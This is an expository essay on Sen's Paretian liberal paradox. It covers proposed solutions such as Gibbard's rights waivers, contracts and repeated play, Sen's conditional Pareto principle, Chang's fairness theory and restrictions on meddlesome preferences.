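In a passage Suzumura quotes, Gibbard compares his second condition with Sen's by how many pairs of alternatives a person has a say over and how strong that say is. Sen's condition gives a person "a special voice on only one pair of alternatives", but that voice is strong, because the person's preference between the two prevails whatever their other preferences are. Gibbard's condition gives a person a voice on many pairs, but others may override it unless the person unconditionally prefers the feature that distinguishes one alternative from the other.

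Neither condition is simply a weaker form of the other, as the earlier example of Ana and Ben shows. In that example, giving each of them one limited right and applying the Pareto principle excluded every state. Gibbard's second condition creates no conflict there. Ana prefers pink whatever Ben does, so her right applies. Ben wants the rooms to match, so he has no unconditional preference and therefore no right. Society can choose Ana's favourite state, (pink, white), where her colour is listed first.

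The wall-colour profile shows the reverse. Suppose A may choose only when B's walls are white, and B may choose only when A's are yellow. These rights satisfy minimal liberalism. They exclude yw, and the Pareto principle excludes wy, but society can still choose ww or yy. The conflict at this profile appears only if A may also choose when B's walls are yellow and B may also choose when A's are white.

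The second result therefore gives Sen a reply to Gibbard's objection. Its principle gives everyone the same kind of right over every feature of their own and is consistent, yet it still conflicts with the Pareto principle. This does not establish that the Pareto principle is the one to give up. Gibbard kept it and changed the rights, so that a right lapses when using it could leave its holder no better off. Karni (1976) restates and criticises this solution in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*.

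## Waiving and trading rights

Gibbard defended letting rights lapse by appealing to what he called "a strong libertarian tradition of free contract", in which people may use their rights or bargain them away as they like. But under his rule, a right lapses when people's preferences imply that its holder would be wise not to use it, even if nobody has agreed to anything. A contract requires the people involved to make a deal and then keep it.

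### Gibbard's waiver rule

Suppose that person i has a right to x over y and prefers x. Using the right replaces y with x, but other changes may follow. Somebody else may have a right to replace x with z, or everybody may prefer z to x, and z may then be replaced in turn. If a series of such changes leads to a state that i likes no better than y, the right lapses.

Suzumura gives the exact condition. Person i waives the right to x over y if there is a sequence of available states z₁, z₂, …, zₖ, starting at z₁ = x, such that

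- at each step, everyone strictly prefers the new state to the old one, or someone other than i strictly prefers it and has a right over the two;
- i likes y at least as much as the last state, zₖ, and zₖ is not y itself.

If no such sequence exists, the right stands, and society must not choose y when x is available.

The rankings at the wall-colour profile, with A's colour first, are

A: ww, yw, wy, yy

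B: yy, yw, wy, ww.

Each of them has two preferences that a right would protect.

| Right | What the others could do next | How the holder compares the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, to ww over yw | B moves to wy | A prefers yw to wy | Waived |
| B's, to yy over yw | A moves to wy | B prefers yw to wy | Waived |
| A's, to wy over yy | Both prefer yw | A prefers yw to yy | Stands |
| B's, to wy over ww | Both prefer yw | B prefers yw to ww | Stands |

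A's remaining right excludes yy, B's excludes ww, and unanimity excludes wy. Society therefore chooses yw, in which each person lives with the colour they reject.

The requirement that the last state must not be y itself matters here. After A replaces yy with wy, unanimity leads to yw, and from there B could use a right to return to yy. If the rule treated that return as a loss for A, A's right to wy over yy would lapse too, as would B's right to wy over ww. Suzumura defends the exception by arguing that a person who returns to the starting point still has the right that applies there, but may have no right over a different final state.

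In the book example, only Prude's right lapses. If he uses it to replace p (he reads) with n (nobody reads), Lewd can use his own right to replace n with l (Lewd reads), which Prude likes less than p. Lewd keeps his right to l over n because both men prefer p to l, and moving from l to p would give Lewd his favourite outcome. Lewd's right rules out n and the shared preference for p rules out l, so Prude reads the book.

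Gibbard proved that some rule respects all the surviving rights and the Pareto principle at every profile. His waiver also resolves the earlier matching example, where A wants the rooms to match, B wants them to differ, and enforcing all the rights rules out every state. Two of the four rights lapse there, leaving ww and yw as acceptable choices.

### Objections and attempted repairs

Suzumura finds the result at the wall-colour profile "rather hard to swallow", and asks why people should have to live with a colour that they unconditionally dislike. One answer is that A and B both prefer this to living with the colours they like. A minds B's yellow walls more than A would mind having yellow walls and would gladly accept an exchange, but nobody has offered one. The tradition of free contract lets people choose whether to give up a right, whereas Gibbard's rule takes the right away because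 they would have a reason to give it up. Suzumura grants that his own solution, which lets each person have the colour they want, ignores this tradition, but he still considers it reasonable in this case.

The rule also depends on options that society does not choose. Suppose that Lewd moves abroad and can no longer read the book, so that only n and p remain. Lewd then has no reply to Prude's right, so the right is in force again and society must choose n, even though it chose p when l was also available. Karni proved that no rule can give everybody rights of this kind and avoid such dependence while also meeting the other standard conditions. Karni observes that if the chosen state is supposed to be the just one, then justice becomes relative to what is feasible.

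Karni's other criticism is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. The example, from Gibbard, involves Edwin, Angelina and a judge. Edwin has a right to stay single, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge. Edwin's first choice is for them both to stay single, his second is to marry Angelina, and his last is for her to marry the judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both report their preferences honestly, Edwin's right stands and they stay single.

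Now suppose Angelina falsely claims that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. Going by her claim, she will marry the judge if Edwin stays single. He would hate that, so his right lapses and he has to marry her. He can respond by falsely claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself, and his right then stands. But if Angelina keeps to her story, she marries the judge under the rule, which is the outcome they both like least. The result therefore depends on threats, counter-threats and who gives way first.

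The economist Jerry Kelly tried to repair the conditions for a waiver. Under Gibbard's rule, a right lapses even if the worst that can follow leaves its holder as well off as before. Kelly thought this was too cautious and proposed that a right should lapse only if its holder could end up strictly worse off. Under a further revision, a right survives if its holder could repair the damage by a later series of moves that others could not spoil in turn. Kelly wrote that the changes made no significant difference to Gibbard's theorems.

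Suzumura proved that both revisions bring the impossibility back, even without the Pareto principle. His example is a version of the matching problem with ties. A ranks ww first and yy second, with wy and yw tied at the bottom. B ranks yw first and wy second, with ww and yy tied at the bottom. Whenever one of them uses a right, the other can respond with a move that leaves the first person exactly as well off as at the start. Gibbard's rule therefore waives all four rights, so every state is acceptable. Kelly's stricter test waives none of them, and together they exclude every state.

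Kelly's first revision differs from Gibbard's rule only when there are ties of this sort. The second revision fails more widely, because it leaves all four rights in force even in the original matching example, which has no ties. Suzumura then tried two compromises. The first restored Gibbard's weaker test, on the ground that using a right takes a good deal of information and should bring some gain, but kept the allowance for later repairs. It failed at the same profile. The second protected only people with unconditional preferences, and it conflicts with even a weak form of the Pareto principle once there are three people. Suzumura remarks that one might be tempted to compare the whole system to "a fragile glasswork". Gibbard's original version works, but only because it waives rights so readily.

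### The wall colours as a Prisoner's Dilemma

The economist Ben Fine pointed out in 1975 that Sen's problem resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, construct examples of the paradox from games and games from examples of the paradox. Their payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma fit the wall colours exactly (A's payoff comes first):

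| | B paints white | B paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| A paints yellow | 5, 5 | −1, 6 |
| A paints white | 6, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B paints white, A gets 6 from white walls and 5 from yellow. If B paints yellow, A gets 0 from white and −1 from yellow. White is therefore better for A in both cases, and by the same reasoning yellow is better for B whatever A does. So A paints white and B paints yellow, and each gets 0, although each would get 5 if A painted yellow and B painted white.

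The book example has the same structure if there are two copies, so that both men can read. Prude would rather not read, whether or not Lewd does, but would accept reading if it kept Lewd from doing so. Suppose Lewd would rather read, whether or not Prude does, and would like it best if they both read. Prude then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, "nobody", "only Prude", "only Lewd", "both", and Lewd ranks them "both", "only Prude", "only Lewd", "nobody". These are A's and B's rankings with reading in place of yellow paint. If each man decides for himself, only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did.

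Many examples of the paradox do not have this structure. When Ana wanted pink walls and Ben wanted the rooms to match, Ben's best colour depended on Ana's. Where the structure does apply, it explains why separate decisions fail. A cannot safely aim for yw alone, because A's worst outcome is for both to paint their walls yellow, so each needs some assurance about what the other will do.

Suzumura used the mathematician Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, in which players choose policies for responding to one another, to examine what would happen if each person could predict the other. Suppose A's policy is to paint yellow only if B paints white, and B's is to paint white if A has adopted that policy and yellow otherwise. The result is yw. If either abandons the arrangement, the best they can get is wy, which both like less. In Suzumura's analysis, yw and wy are the only outcomes that are stable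 in this sense for both people, and of the two only yw is Pareto-efficient. The solution fails when one person wants to match and the other wants to differ, because no outcome is then stable for both. It also assumes that each person can foresee the other's policy, which is roughly the assurance that a contract is supposed to provide.

### The case for trading rights

A binding contract would solve the problem. Prude promises to read the book, Lewd promises not to, and both get an outcome they prefer. In *Lewd and Prude*, a blog post prompted by the philosopher G. A. Cohen's discussion of the example, Holbo (2009) calls this outcome perfectly consistent with liberalism because both men are using their freedom to make agreements. The agreement may be foolish, but liberals have never promised to protect people from foolish agreements.

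The economist James Buchanan objected more fundamentally to Sen's idea of a right, arguing that once society has chosen a complete social state, nobody has anything left to decide. His paper dates from 1975, according to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015), but appeared in print only in 1996. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* describes an alternative view, in which each person has a separate set of permitted actions and the outcome results from their choices without anyone having chosen it. People can always exercise such rights, even if they all dislike the result. They can also trade them, as when Prude offers to read a book that he is free to leave alone. The political philosopher Brian Barry also defended free contract.

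Harel and Nitzan formalized the idea, and Suzumura sets out their scheme for the single copy of the book. Prude ranks p between n and l, so in this sense he cares more about the difference between n and l than about the difference between n and p. Lewd ranks l between p and n, so he cares more about the difference between p and n than about the difference between l and n. Each therefore values the other's right more than his own, and they exchange rights. Prude now decides between l and n and chooses n, while Lewd decides between n and p and chooses p. This excludes l and n, so society chooses p, which is also what unanimity requires.

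Suzumura objects that Prude now decides whether Lewd may read, according to Prude's preferences, and that liberals should regard this as paternalism. That conclusion does not seem to follow if Lewd freely agreed to the exchange. People often give others some control over what they do, for example by taking a job, and we do not usually call their employers paternalists.

Suzumura's formal objection is harder to answer. Harel and Nitzan also let people exchange single states between their protected pairs. Suppose one person is decisive over x and y and over v and z, and another is decisive over v and x and over w and z. These rights are coherent because the pairs form an open chain, y–x–v–z–w. If the two exchange y for z, the first person's pair x, y becomes x, z, and the other's pair w, z becomes w, y. The pairs x–z, z–v and v–x now form a critical loop that includes rights of both people.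 An exchange meant to reconcile rights with unanimity can therefore make the rights conflict with one another. It is also unclear what it would mean to trade only one of the two states in a protected pair.

This objection applies to Harel and Nitzan's scheme but not to the ordinary contract between Prude and Lewd. Even so, that contract doesn't refute Sen's theorem. Once Prude has promised to read, he is no longer decisive over whether he reads, so the solution replaces minimal liberalism with a right that its holder can trade away. Moreover, allowing trade guarantees an efficient outcome only if people make every trade that would benefit them and keep their promises.

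### Sen's replies and the effect of repeated play

Sen doubted both. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages, and that Lewd had not found another copy. Sen thought that sending officials into people's homes to check on their reading would threaten liberty more than the problem it was meant to solve. One of Holbo's readers, writing as dsquared, argued similarly that if Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state has to penalise him and, if he refuses to pay, eventually use force. Another reader, Rich Puchalsky, replied that the two men could have an agreement between friends and leave the state out of it.

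However, signing an agreement between friends does not change what either man wants. Whatever the other does, Prude still prefers not to read the book and Lewd still prefers to read it, so each gains by breaking his promise. Saari and Petron acknowledge that Sen raised incentive problems with the contractual approach, but they argue that people who deal with each other repeatedly can often overcome them.

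In tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If A and B both play it with the payoffs in the table, and A breaks the agreement once before returning to it, A gains 1 in that round by getting 6 instead of 5. In the next round B retaliates while A cooperates, and A loses 6 by getting −1 instead of 5. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, breaking the agreement once benefits A only if 1 is more than 6δ, so δ must be below one sixth. Permanent defection gains 1 at first and loses 5 in every later round, which benefits A only under the same condition. With these numbers, A and B can sustain the agreement without a court unless they care very little about the future.

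Tit-for-tat needs repeated decisions, and people rarely repaint their bedroom walls. The book example fits better if new books keep arriving, as in the series of comics that Holbo jokingly proposed, where Lewd turns up with a new pornographic novel in every issue. Saari and Petron add that people can also retaliate over a different matter. They prove that in every cycle of the kind Sen describes, each person is harmed by somebody else's decision on a pair of states that the harmed person ranks the opposite way, with at least one other state in between. Anyone who imposes such a loss is therefore open to one in return, although retaliation among several people may require coordination.

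This is a good answer to Sen's point about temptation, but Saari and Petron recognise that it has limits. The players must not discount the future too heavily, and they must expect the relationship to continue indefinitely. If both know which novel will be the last, neither has a reason to keep the agreement for that one. Knowing this, they have no reason to keep it for the novel before, and so on back to the first.

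Repeated play does much less to solve the problem of policing. Prude and Lewd don't need the state, and they may prefer being watched by each other to being watched by an official, but each must still find out whether the other has kept his word. Lewd can't retaliate if he doesn't know that Prude skipped a chapter. More private matters are harder to observe, and the theorem is meant for private matters.

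Saari and Petron also consider outside enforcement, using an example from Katri Sieberg's work on crime. A prostitute and a customer cannot sue each other, so either may cheat, and a pimp makes the deal safe for both. In their model, the enforcer charges each side a small fee, fines a cheat more than cheating would bring in, and pays the victim more than the victim lost. Each side then does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. Enforcement can work in this model, but the enforcer has to know who cheated, so the problem of policing remains.

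Sen's remaining reply is that Prude or Lewd may have good reason never to offer the contract. Lewd would be happier if Prude read the book, but he may also think that what Prude reads is Prude's own business, and decline to bargain over it. This would not be irrational, since someone can prefer an outcome without wanting to bring it about by any available means. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, says that thinking about the paradox can affect how we interpret both "preference" and "unanimity". Tit-for-tat does not answer this reply, because it explains how people can keep a bargain they already want to make. If Lewd makes no offer, he and Prude remain at l, which violates the Pareto principle. A defender of free contract can accept that outcome as one more free choice, but only by giving up the Pareto principle as a requirement on outcomes.

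### Rights that people may not sign away

Some contracts are objectionable even if both sides want them and will honor them. Few people would let a poor man sell himself into slavery for a regular supply of food, for example. *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu 2007) gives the example of a firm that offers excellent pay and generous holidays but reserves the right to sexually harass its workers. Until the 1930s, many American firms required new workers to sign yellow-dog contracts, giving up the right to join a union. Congress made these contracts unenforceable in 1932.

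Basu rejects, as a general rule, the common explanation that such bargains are unfair because one side is so much weaker. If courts refused to uphold contracts between rich and poor, the rich would stop making them, and the poor would find it harder to borrow money. He does think some apparently voluntary agreements involve coercion. When robbers with a knife in Delhi made him choose between his watch and his life, he chose to hand over the watch, but he had a right to both. Whether an offer is coercive therefore depends on what people were entitled to beforehand.

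Basu's main argument keeps the Pareto principle and applies even if nobody is coerced. One worker who signs away a right may harm nobody else, while a large number who do so make everyone worse off. His model has infinitely many workers. Suppose each gains 1 by signing, but everyone loses 3 if infinitely many sign. One more signature never changes whether the number is infinite, so it harms no one, and every worker signs. They all end up 2 worse off than under a ban. If a government exempted one worker from the ban, it would help that worker and hurt nobody, but exempting every worker would again leave them all 2 worse off.

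Basu also gives a finite version for readers who doubt arguments that rely on infinity. Most people cannot taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a thousand. Similarly, a worker may not notice when one colleague signs but may notice when two do. Three such workers may all sign, although they would all prefer that nobody did. Unlike A and B, who needed a contract to escape a bad outcome, these workers end up with a bad outcome because each of them is free to make a contract.

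The argument gives little reason to forbid a private deal over a novel, since even many such deals would probably not hurt other people. It applies much better to standard terms of employment, where a clause that most workers accept can change the jobs available to the rest. Someone who cares only about welfare could therefore reasonably want to make a right inalienable in one setting but not in another.

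People could also consider this when they first decide which rights to have. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) examines rights that all members of a community agree to in a constitution. These rights can produce a similar paradox, but if the constitution protects well-chosen actions, such conflicts will be unlikely and will do little harm when they occur. The community would then lose little by forbidding people to trade those rights.

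## Restricting the Pareto principle

If Lewd declines to bargain over what Prude reads, he has a preference that he would not want society to act on. Sen's own solution to the paradox relies on such people. It preserves both men's rights and limits the Pareto principle.

In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen concluded that the paradox shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule". He still saw something very central in the idea that a community cannot reject preferences all its members share, but he objected to applying the principle without asking why people prefer what they do.

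### Why the reasons for a preference might matter

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) recounts an example that Sen used against welfarism. In one state, the government takes some of a rich person's wealth and gives it to a poor person. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, which the poor person enjoys. If each person's utility is the same in both states, a welfarist must judge the states equally good, because under welfarism the source of utility makes no difference.

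The Pareto principle is a much weaker form of welfarism, since it ignores other information only when everyone's preferences agree. The torture example is therefore not a counterexample to it, because the victim would not share the torturer's preference. But if the source of people's utility can matter when they disagree, it might also matter when they agree, and Sen thought the book example showed that it does. Both men prefer p (Prude reads) to l (Lewd reads), but Prude does so because he dislikes the thought of Lewd reading, and Lewd because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. If they both preferred one route for a footpath because each would use it more, their agreement would be a much better reason for society to choose that route, but the Pareto principle treats the two cases alike.

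### Preferences that a person wants counted

Sen's proposal separates the preferences a person has from those the person wants society to count. The paradox remains if everyone wants all their preferences counted, and it disappears along with the Pareto principle if nobody wants any counted. Sen needed a reasonable rule between these extremes, which Suzumura reconstructs using order-extensions.

If the rights assignment is coherent, at least one ranking of all the states includes everyone's preferences within their own protected spheres. Such a ranking is called an order-extension. A liberal, in Sen's sense, compares their own ranking with an order-extension and asks society to count only the preferences that appear in both. As Suzumura notes, liberals never have to withhold a preference about their own protected sphere, because every order-extension includes it.

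Under the conditional Pareto principle, society must not choose y when x is available if everyone wants their preference for x over y to count. Sen proved that this principle is compatible with liberty if the rights assignment is coherent and at least one person is a liberal, even if everyone else is meddlesome. Under these conditions, some social decision function gives an answer for every preference profile, respects all the rights and satisfies the conditional Pareto principle.

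The proof is short if the liberal's order-extension has no ties. If society adopts this order-extension as its ranking, it respects every right, because the order-extension includes every protected preference. Suppose that everyone, including the liberal, wants a preference for x over y counted. The order-extension must also rank x above y, because a liberal counts only preferences that agree with it, so society does not choose y when x is available. Suzumura's full proof also covers ties and several liberals with different order-extensions. The theorem works because everyone must want a preference counted for unanimity to hold, so one person can prevent unanimity by withholding a preference. Society may still choose a state that everyone likes less than another, which the original Pareto principle forbids.

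In the book profile, the only order-extension is l, n, p, where n is the state in which nobody reads. Prude's own ranking is n, p, l, which agrees with the order-extension only in placing n above p. If Prude is the liberal, he wants only his preference for n over p counted and withholds the other two, including his preference for p over l. Lewd still wants his own preference for p over l counted, but without Prude's it is not unanimous. Society follows the order-extension, and Lewd reads the book. If Lewd is the liberal instead, he wants only his preference for l over n counted, and the result is the same.

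### Two meddlers and thirteen orderings

The result is less clear at Blau's profile with two meddlers. A's right supports x over y and B's supports z over w, which leaves open how x and z compare. Of the thirteen order-extensions, five put x alone at the top, five put z alone there, and three put them level. Suzumura works through three combinations of a liberal and an ordering:

| Who is liberal | Order-extension used | Society may choose | What both people would prefer |
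|---|---|---|---|
| A | x, y, z, w | x | w |
| B | z, w, x, y | z | y |
| A and B | x and z level, then y, then w | x or z | w to x, and y to z |

The difference matters to both of them because A ranks x second and z last, while B ranks z second and x last. In the first two rows, the liberal uses an ordering that leads to their own second choice. But Sen's definition would also let A use the ordering in B's row, and society would then choose z, A's worst state. When there is one liberal and the ordering has no ties, society always chooses the state at the top of that ordering, so who is liberal matters only because different liberals may use different orderings.

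Suzumura also extended the method to Gibbard's wall-colour profile. In this profile, A unconditionally prefers white walls, B unconditionally prefers yellow, and both prefer yw to wy, where the first letter is A's colour and the second is B's. Since unconditional preferences never form a cycle, some ranking always includes all of them. If at least one person counts only preferences that agree with such a ranking, society can respect both everyone's unconditional preferences and the conditional Pareto principle.

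Three rankings include the unconditional preferences at this profile, and all three have wy at the top and yw at the bottom. Under any of them, if A is the liberal, A withholds the preference for yw over wy, and society chooses wy. The outcome is the same if B is the liberal. Each person then has the colour they want on their own walls, whereas Gibbard's waiver rule gives each the colour they reject.

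### The case against fairness

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson from such conflicts. They studied social welfare functions, which give every complete description of the world a number for how good it is. They proved that if such a function depends on something besides people's utilities, and is continuous in the sense that a small enough change in the amount of one particular good changes the number only slightly, then it sometimes rates one state above another that everybody strictly prefers. They restate the theorem and defend it against critics in Kaplow and Shavell (2004), *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, which has the same title as their original 2001 article.

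The principle that the punishment should fit the crime shows how the argument works. Take two legal regimes in which each person has the same utility, but punishments always fit the crime in the first and never do in the second. Someone who values fitting punishments for their own sake rates the first regime higher. Now give everyone in the second regime slightly more of a good that they all want. Everyone is then better off in the second regime, but because the rating is continuous, a small enough increase still leaves the second regime rated below the first. Suppose, for example, that a society of three people rates a regime by adding up their utilities and adding 5 points if punishments fit. Giving each person 1 more unit of utility in the second regime adds only 3 points, so society still prefers the first regime, although all three people prefer the second.

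The theorem applies to much more than liberty, including the idea that rewards should depend on merit and the view that social decisions should focus on people's capabilities instead of their utilities. Sen himself has argued for judging how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict Between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, exempt only notions of fairness that are solely about the distribution of income.

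Kaplow and Shavell count the result against fairness. Sacrificing some people's welfare to protect others might be justified, but when fairness conflicts with unanimity, the people fairness was supposed to protect are worse off too. Following a principle of fairness anyway is open to the charge of "rule worship", a term from the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart. They add that someone who accepts the Pareto principle cannot consistently give fairness any weight, even in choices where people disagree. Their argument is a serious challenge to Sen. If society insists on l when both men want p, it cannot claim to be protecting either of them from the other, since neither wants the protection.

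Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang objected in 2003 that the theorem establishes less than welfarism in the usual sense. The theorem applies within one society, whose members have fixed preferences. Welfarism also forbids using different welfare functions in different societies for reasons unrelated to welfare, and deriving that part requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell agreed but thought, it seems rightly, that the point was irrelevant, because people who care about merit or fitting punishments want these things to affect decisions within their own society, which their theorem covers.

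### Fairness as a starting point

In an earlier reply, Chang goes further, accepting the Pareto principle for the sake of argument but denying that this rules out fairness. Chang uses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which are about one's own goods and opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people should have. A white applicant may want a law school to exclude black applicants because that would improve his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one.

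A utilitarian who counts external preferences may have to support persecution. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that this would require a fantastic intensity of hatred, which no actual Nazi had. Chang answers that ordinary hatred is enough if there are many persecutors and few victims. Giving external preferences less weight would only change the number of persecutors required, so a satisfactory theory has to exclude them completely.

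Dworkin argued that counting external preferences gives some people's interests double weight. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring them could equally be called undercounting. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, but argues that we add up everyone's preferences because we owe everyone equal concern, and that a preference that some people should matter less contradicts that reason. Chang still counts personal preferences that have a moral source, such as that of an environmentalist who enjoys spending her own time recycling because she believes in it.

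In the book example, counting only personal preferences gives the ranking l, n, p, the same as the order-extension that Sen's liberal uses. Since both men prefer p to l, this ranking violates the Pareto principle. Chang therefore excludes external preferences only when people disagree. If everyone prefers p to l, society ranks p above l whatever their motives. The exclusion was meant to keep people from having to make sacrifices for other people's prejudices, and nobody makes a sacrifice when everyone gains. Refusing to move from l to p would overrule both men's judgement about what matters most to them.

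Fairness still matters in this theory because it determines the starting point. Suppose society must also divide a fixed amount of wealth between Prude and Lewd. Both would get the same satisfaction from the same amount, and each addition would be worth less to them than the one before. Lewd also enjoys seeing Prude worse off. A utilitarian who counts that enjoyment gives Lewd the larger share. In Chang's theory, the fair state is the one in which Lewd reads and the two men have equal wealth. Both would prefer that Prude read and the shares stay equal, so some states are better for both than the fair one. Among these, the fairness ranking again favours equal wealth, and society chooses p with equal shares.

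Chang's procedure uses information about fairness, satisfies the Pareto principle and never produces a cycle. It avoids the theorem by giving up continuity. A tiny gain for everyone can move a state above a fairer one, because the Pareto principle always comes first. Kaplow and Shavell find this odd. Suppose a reform makes everybody better off, one person by only a penny. Society must adopt it even if the others want it for malicious reasons. If that person loses a penny instead, the others' malice no longer counts in the reform's favour. Chang replies that a loss to somebody, however small, makes a difference because society then has to justify imposing it.

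That reply will not persuade someone who thinks a penny too small to matter. But Chang also points out that the continuity condition excludes some purely welfarist rules. One such rule ranks states by the welfare of the worst-off person, and uses the welfare of the next worst-off only to break a tie. A small gain to the worst-off person can then outweigh any loss to the others. A welfarist therefore need not accept the condition. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem remains a strong objection to anyone who trades fairness against welfare at a steady rate, but it doesn't refute a theory that uses fairness only to settle disagreements.

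Another drawback of Chang's theory, shared with Gibbard's waiver, is that society's ranking of n and p depends on whether Lewd is able to read the book. Chang defends this dependence on the grounds that Prude has a reason to give up his right only if Lewd might otherwise read it.

### Who decides which preferences count?

Sen lets people restrict their own preferences, which sounds less intrusive than having a theory do it, but liberals who do this need to know everyone's rights and everyone's wishes about them. Suzumura also allows for a passive liberal, who only wants to respect other people's rights and leaves a well-informed umpire to construct the order-extension. At the two meddlers' profile, that umpire could decide between A's second choice and A's worst. Suzumura acknowledges that a liberal's veto supports "further arbitrary additions" as well as the protected preferences and their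 consequences.

This arbitrariness is limited because every order-extension respects all the rights. At the book and wall-colour profiles, the liberal can use any extension without changing the result. At the two meddlers' profile, the umpire could avoid favouring either person by ranking x and z equally, but something else would then have to determine which state comes about.

Chang doubts that a voluntary liberal restricts the Pareto principle. If Lewd refuses the exchange because he respects Prude's liberty, then all things considered he does not prefer p to l. The two men are therefore not unanimous, and the ordinary Pareto principle permits l. Sen replied that Lewd might still be happier if Prude read, so the two men would remain unanimous in terms of happiness or desire. Chang finds little force in a Pareto principle based on happiness or desire. A woman living alone might enjoy a book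 but leave it unread because of a moral commitment, and few people would say that society does wrong by letting her. Lewd gets the book under either interpretation of preference, and Kaplow and Shavell's complaint is much weaker because he has chosen to decline the exchange.

The paradox returns if Prude and Lewd both want their preference for p counted. Neither is then a liberal, so Sen's theorem offers no solution. Sen considered letting an outsider decide that parts of their preferences should not count. The outsider could then choose l, but only by overruling both men to protect rights that neither wants to use.

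Chang's theory gives outsiders influence in a different way. Suppose a third person has nothing to do with the book but prefers l out of respect for liberty. The preference for p is then no longer unanimous, so the fairness ranking decides and puts l first, although Prude and Lewd both prefer p. Chang replies that this bystander cannot stop the two men from making an agreement, and suggests that the requirement of unanimous consent could be relaxed. Without that change, one dissenter is enough to put the fair state first. Chang expects that in a large population somebody will almost always prefer the fair state, so the theory would usually recommend the same choices as fairness alone.

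In his Nobel lecture, Sen argued that personal liberty and unanimity limit each other, and that society should weigh them using information about the priorities people themselves endorse, including their political values as well as their desires. He no longer looked for a general rule about which preferences to discard. Society may need to do this weighing in stages, first settling the priorities and then applying them to particular choices. This is an attractive answer to the question of who decides, but Prude and Lewd may also disagree about the priorities, and society would then need another rule for combining their views.

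## Limiting rights or preferences where people care about each other's choices

Private rights and efficiency lead to the same outcome when nobody cares what other people do in private. If Ana prefers pink walls and Ben does not care about her room, painting it pink makes her better off without affecting him. The strong form of the Pareto principle, which rules out an outcome if somebody prefers another and nobody objects, would require pink walls even if Ana had no right to them.

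The same is true of any assignment of rights, as long as everyone is indifferent between the two states in each pair assigned to someone else. When society follows a right, the right-holder gains and nobody loses, and when it follows a unanimous preference, everybody gains. A series of such moves therefore cannot form a cycle.

Prude and Lewd care strongly about each other's choices. Sen's liberal voluntarily discounts some of their own preferences, but other writers have looked for a rule that limits either what people may want or when their rights apply.

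### Ruling out meddling

Julian Blau defined meddling precisely. As Suzumura explains it, a person meddles if they oppose the other person's preference over that person's protected pair more strongly than they care about their own pair. Blau measured strength by position in the ranking. A preference for w over z is stronger than one for x over y if w ranks at least as high as x, z ranks at least as low as y, and the two pairs differ. Prude ranks the states, from best to worst, n (nobody reads), p (Prude reads), l (Lewd reads). His preference for n over l, which opposes Lewd's, is therefore stronger than his preference for n over p, his own pair. Lewd meddles in the same way.

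Blau proposed suspending rights when everybody meddles. For two people with one right each, this is enough to prevent a cycle. A cycle can arise only if their rankings follow the pattern of Blau's profile or, when the two pairs share a state, the pattern of the book example. Both people are meddlers in each pattern.

The condition fails with three people. Suppose that A decides between x and y, B between z and w, and C between u and v, and that they rank the six states as follows.

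A: v, x, w, u, y, z

B: y, z, v, x, w, u

C: w, u, y, z, v, x

All three prefer y to z, w to u and v to x. Together with their rights, this gives

x P y, y P z, z P w, w P u, u P v and v P x.

Yet nobody meddles in Blau's sense. Each person ranks their own two states second and fifth. Where their preference opposes somebody else's right, they rank the two states involved either first and fourth or third and sixth.

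In 1977 the economist Friedrich Breyer studied how to restrict preferences when people have rights over whole issues, such as everything to do with their own walls. One restriction that works for any number of people is that everyone compares states by their own private feature first and considers anything else only to break ties. Then neither a right nor a unanimous preference can move anyone to a private feature they like less. Each use of a right moves somebody to one they like more, so society's preferences cannot form a cycle.

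This condition is restrictive, since only eight of the 24 strict rankings of the two-room states meet it. It excludes malicious people, but also a man who would give up his favourite food if that got his brother to stop smoking. A constitution also cannot determine what people want. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) calls a ban on meddlesome preferences utopian, because many social problems exist only because some people want to do what others think is wrong.

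Wulf Gaertner and Lorenz Krüger restricted rights rather than preferences. Under their 1981 proposal, a right applies only if its holder's preferences are "self-supporting", which depends on the holder's own ranking. Krüger and Gaertner (1983), in *Alternative libertarian claims and Sen's paradox*, compare this with Gibbard's waivers, under which other people can remove a right by misreporting their preferences, as Angelina did with Edwin's. The self-supporting condition has the advantage of preventing this manipulation. It is also enough to avoid Sen's result, according to *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023), which relates it to a similar condition that Dougherty and Edward proposed four decades after Gaertner and Krüger. But a right that depends on how its holder ranks the states is still weaker than Sen's, which protects Prude and Lewd whatever else they want.

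### Why consistent people look inconsistent

Saari traced the paradox to the information that a rule must ignore when somebody is decisive. In the book example, the rule uses only these preferences:

| | n and p | p and l | l and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | n over p | p over l | – |
| Lewd | – | p over l | l over n |
| Society | n over p | p over l | l over n |

A dash marks a preference that has no effect because the other man decides. Prude prefers n to l. If he preferred l to n, his preferences would run in a circle, from n to p to l and back to n, but his row in the table would stay the same. Lewd's preferences would form the same circle if he preferred n to p. Two people with these circular preferences would agree on all three pairs, so a cycle would be the natural result. The rule cannot distinguish them from the real Prude and Lewd, whose rankings are consistent.

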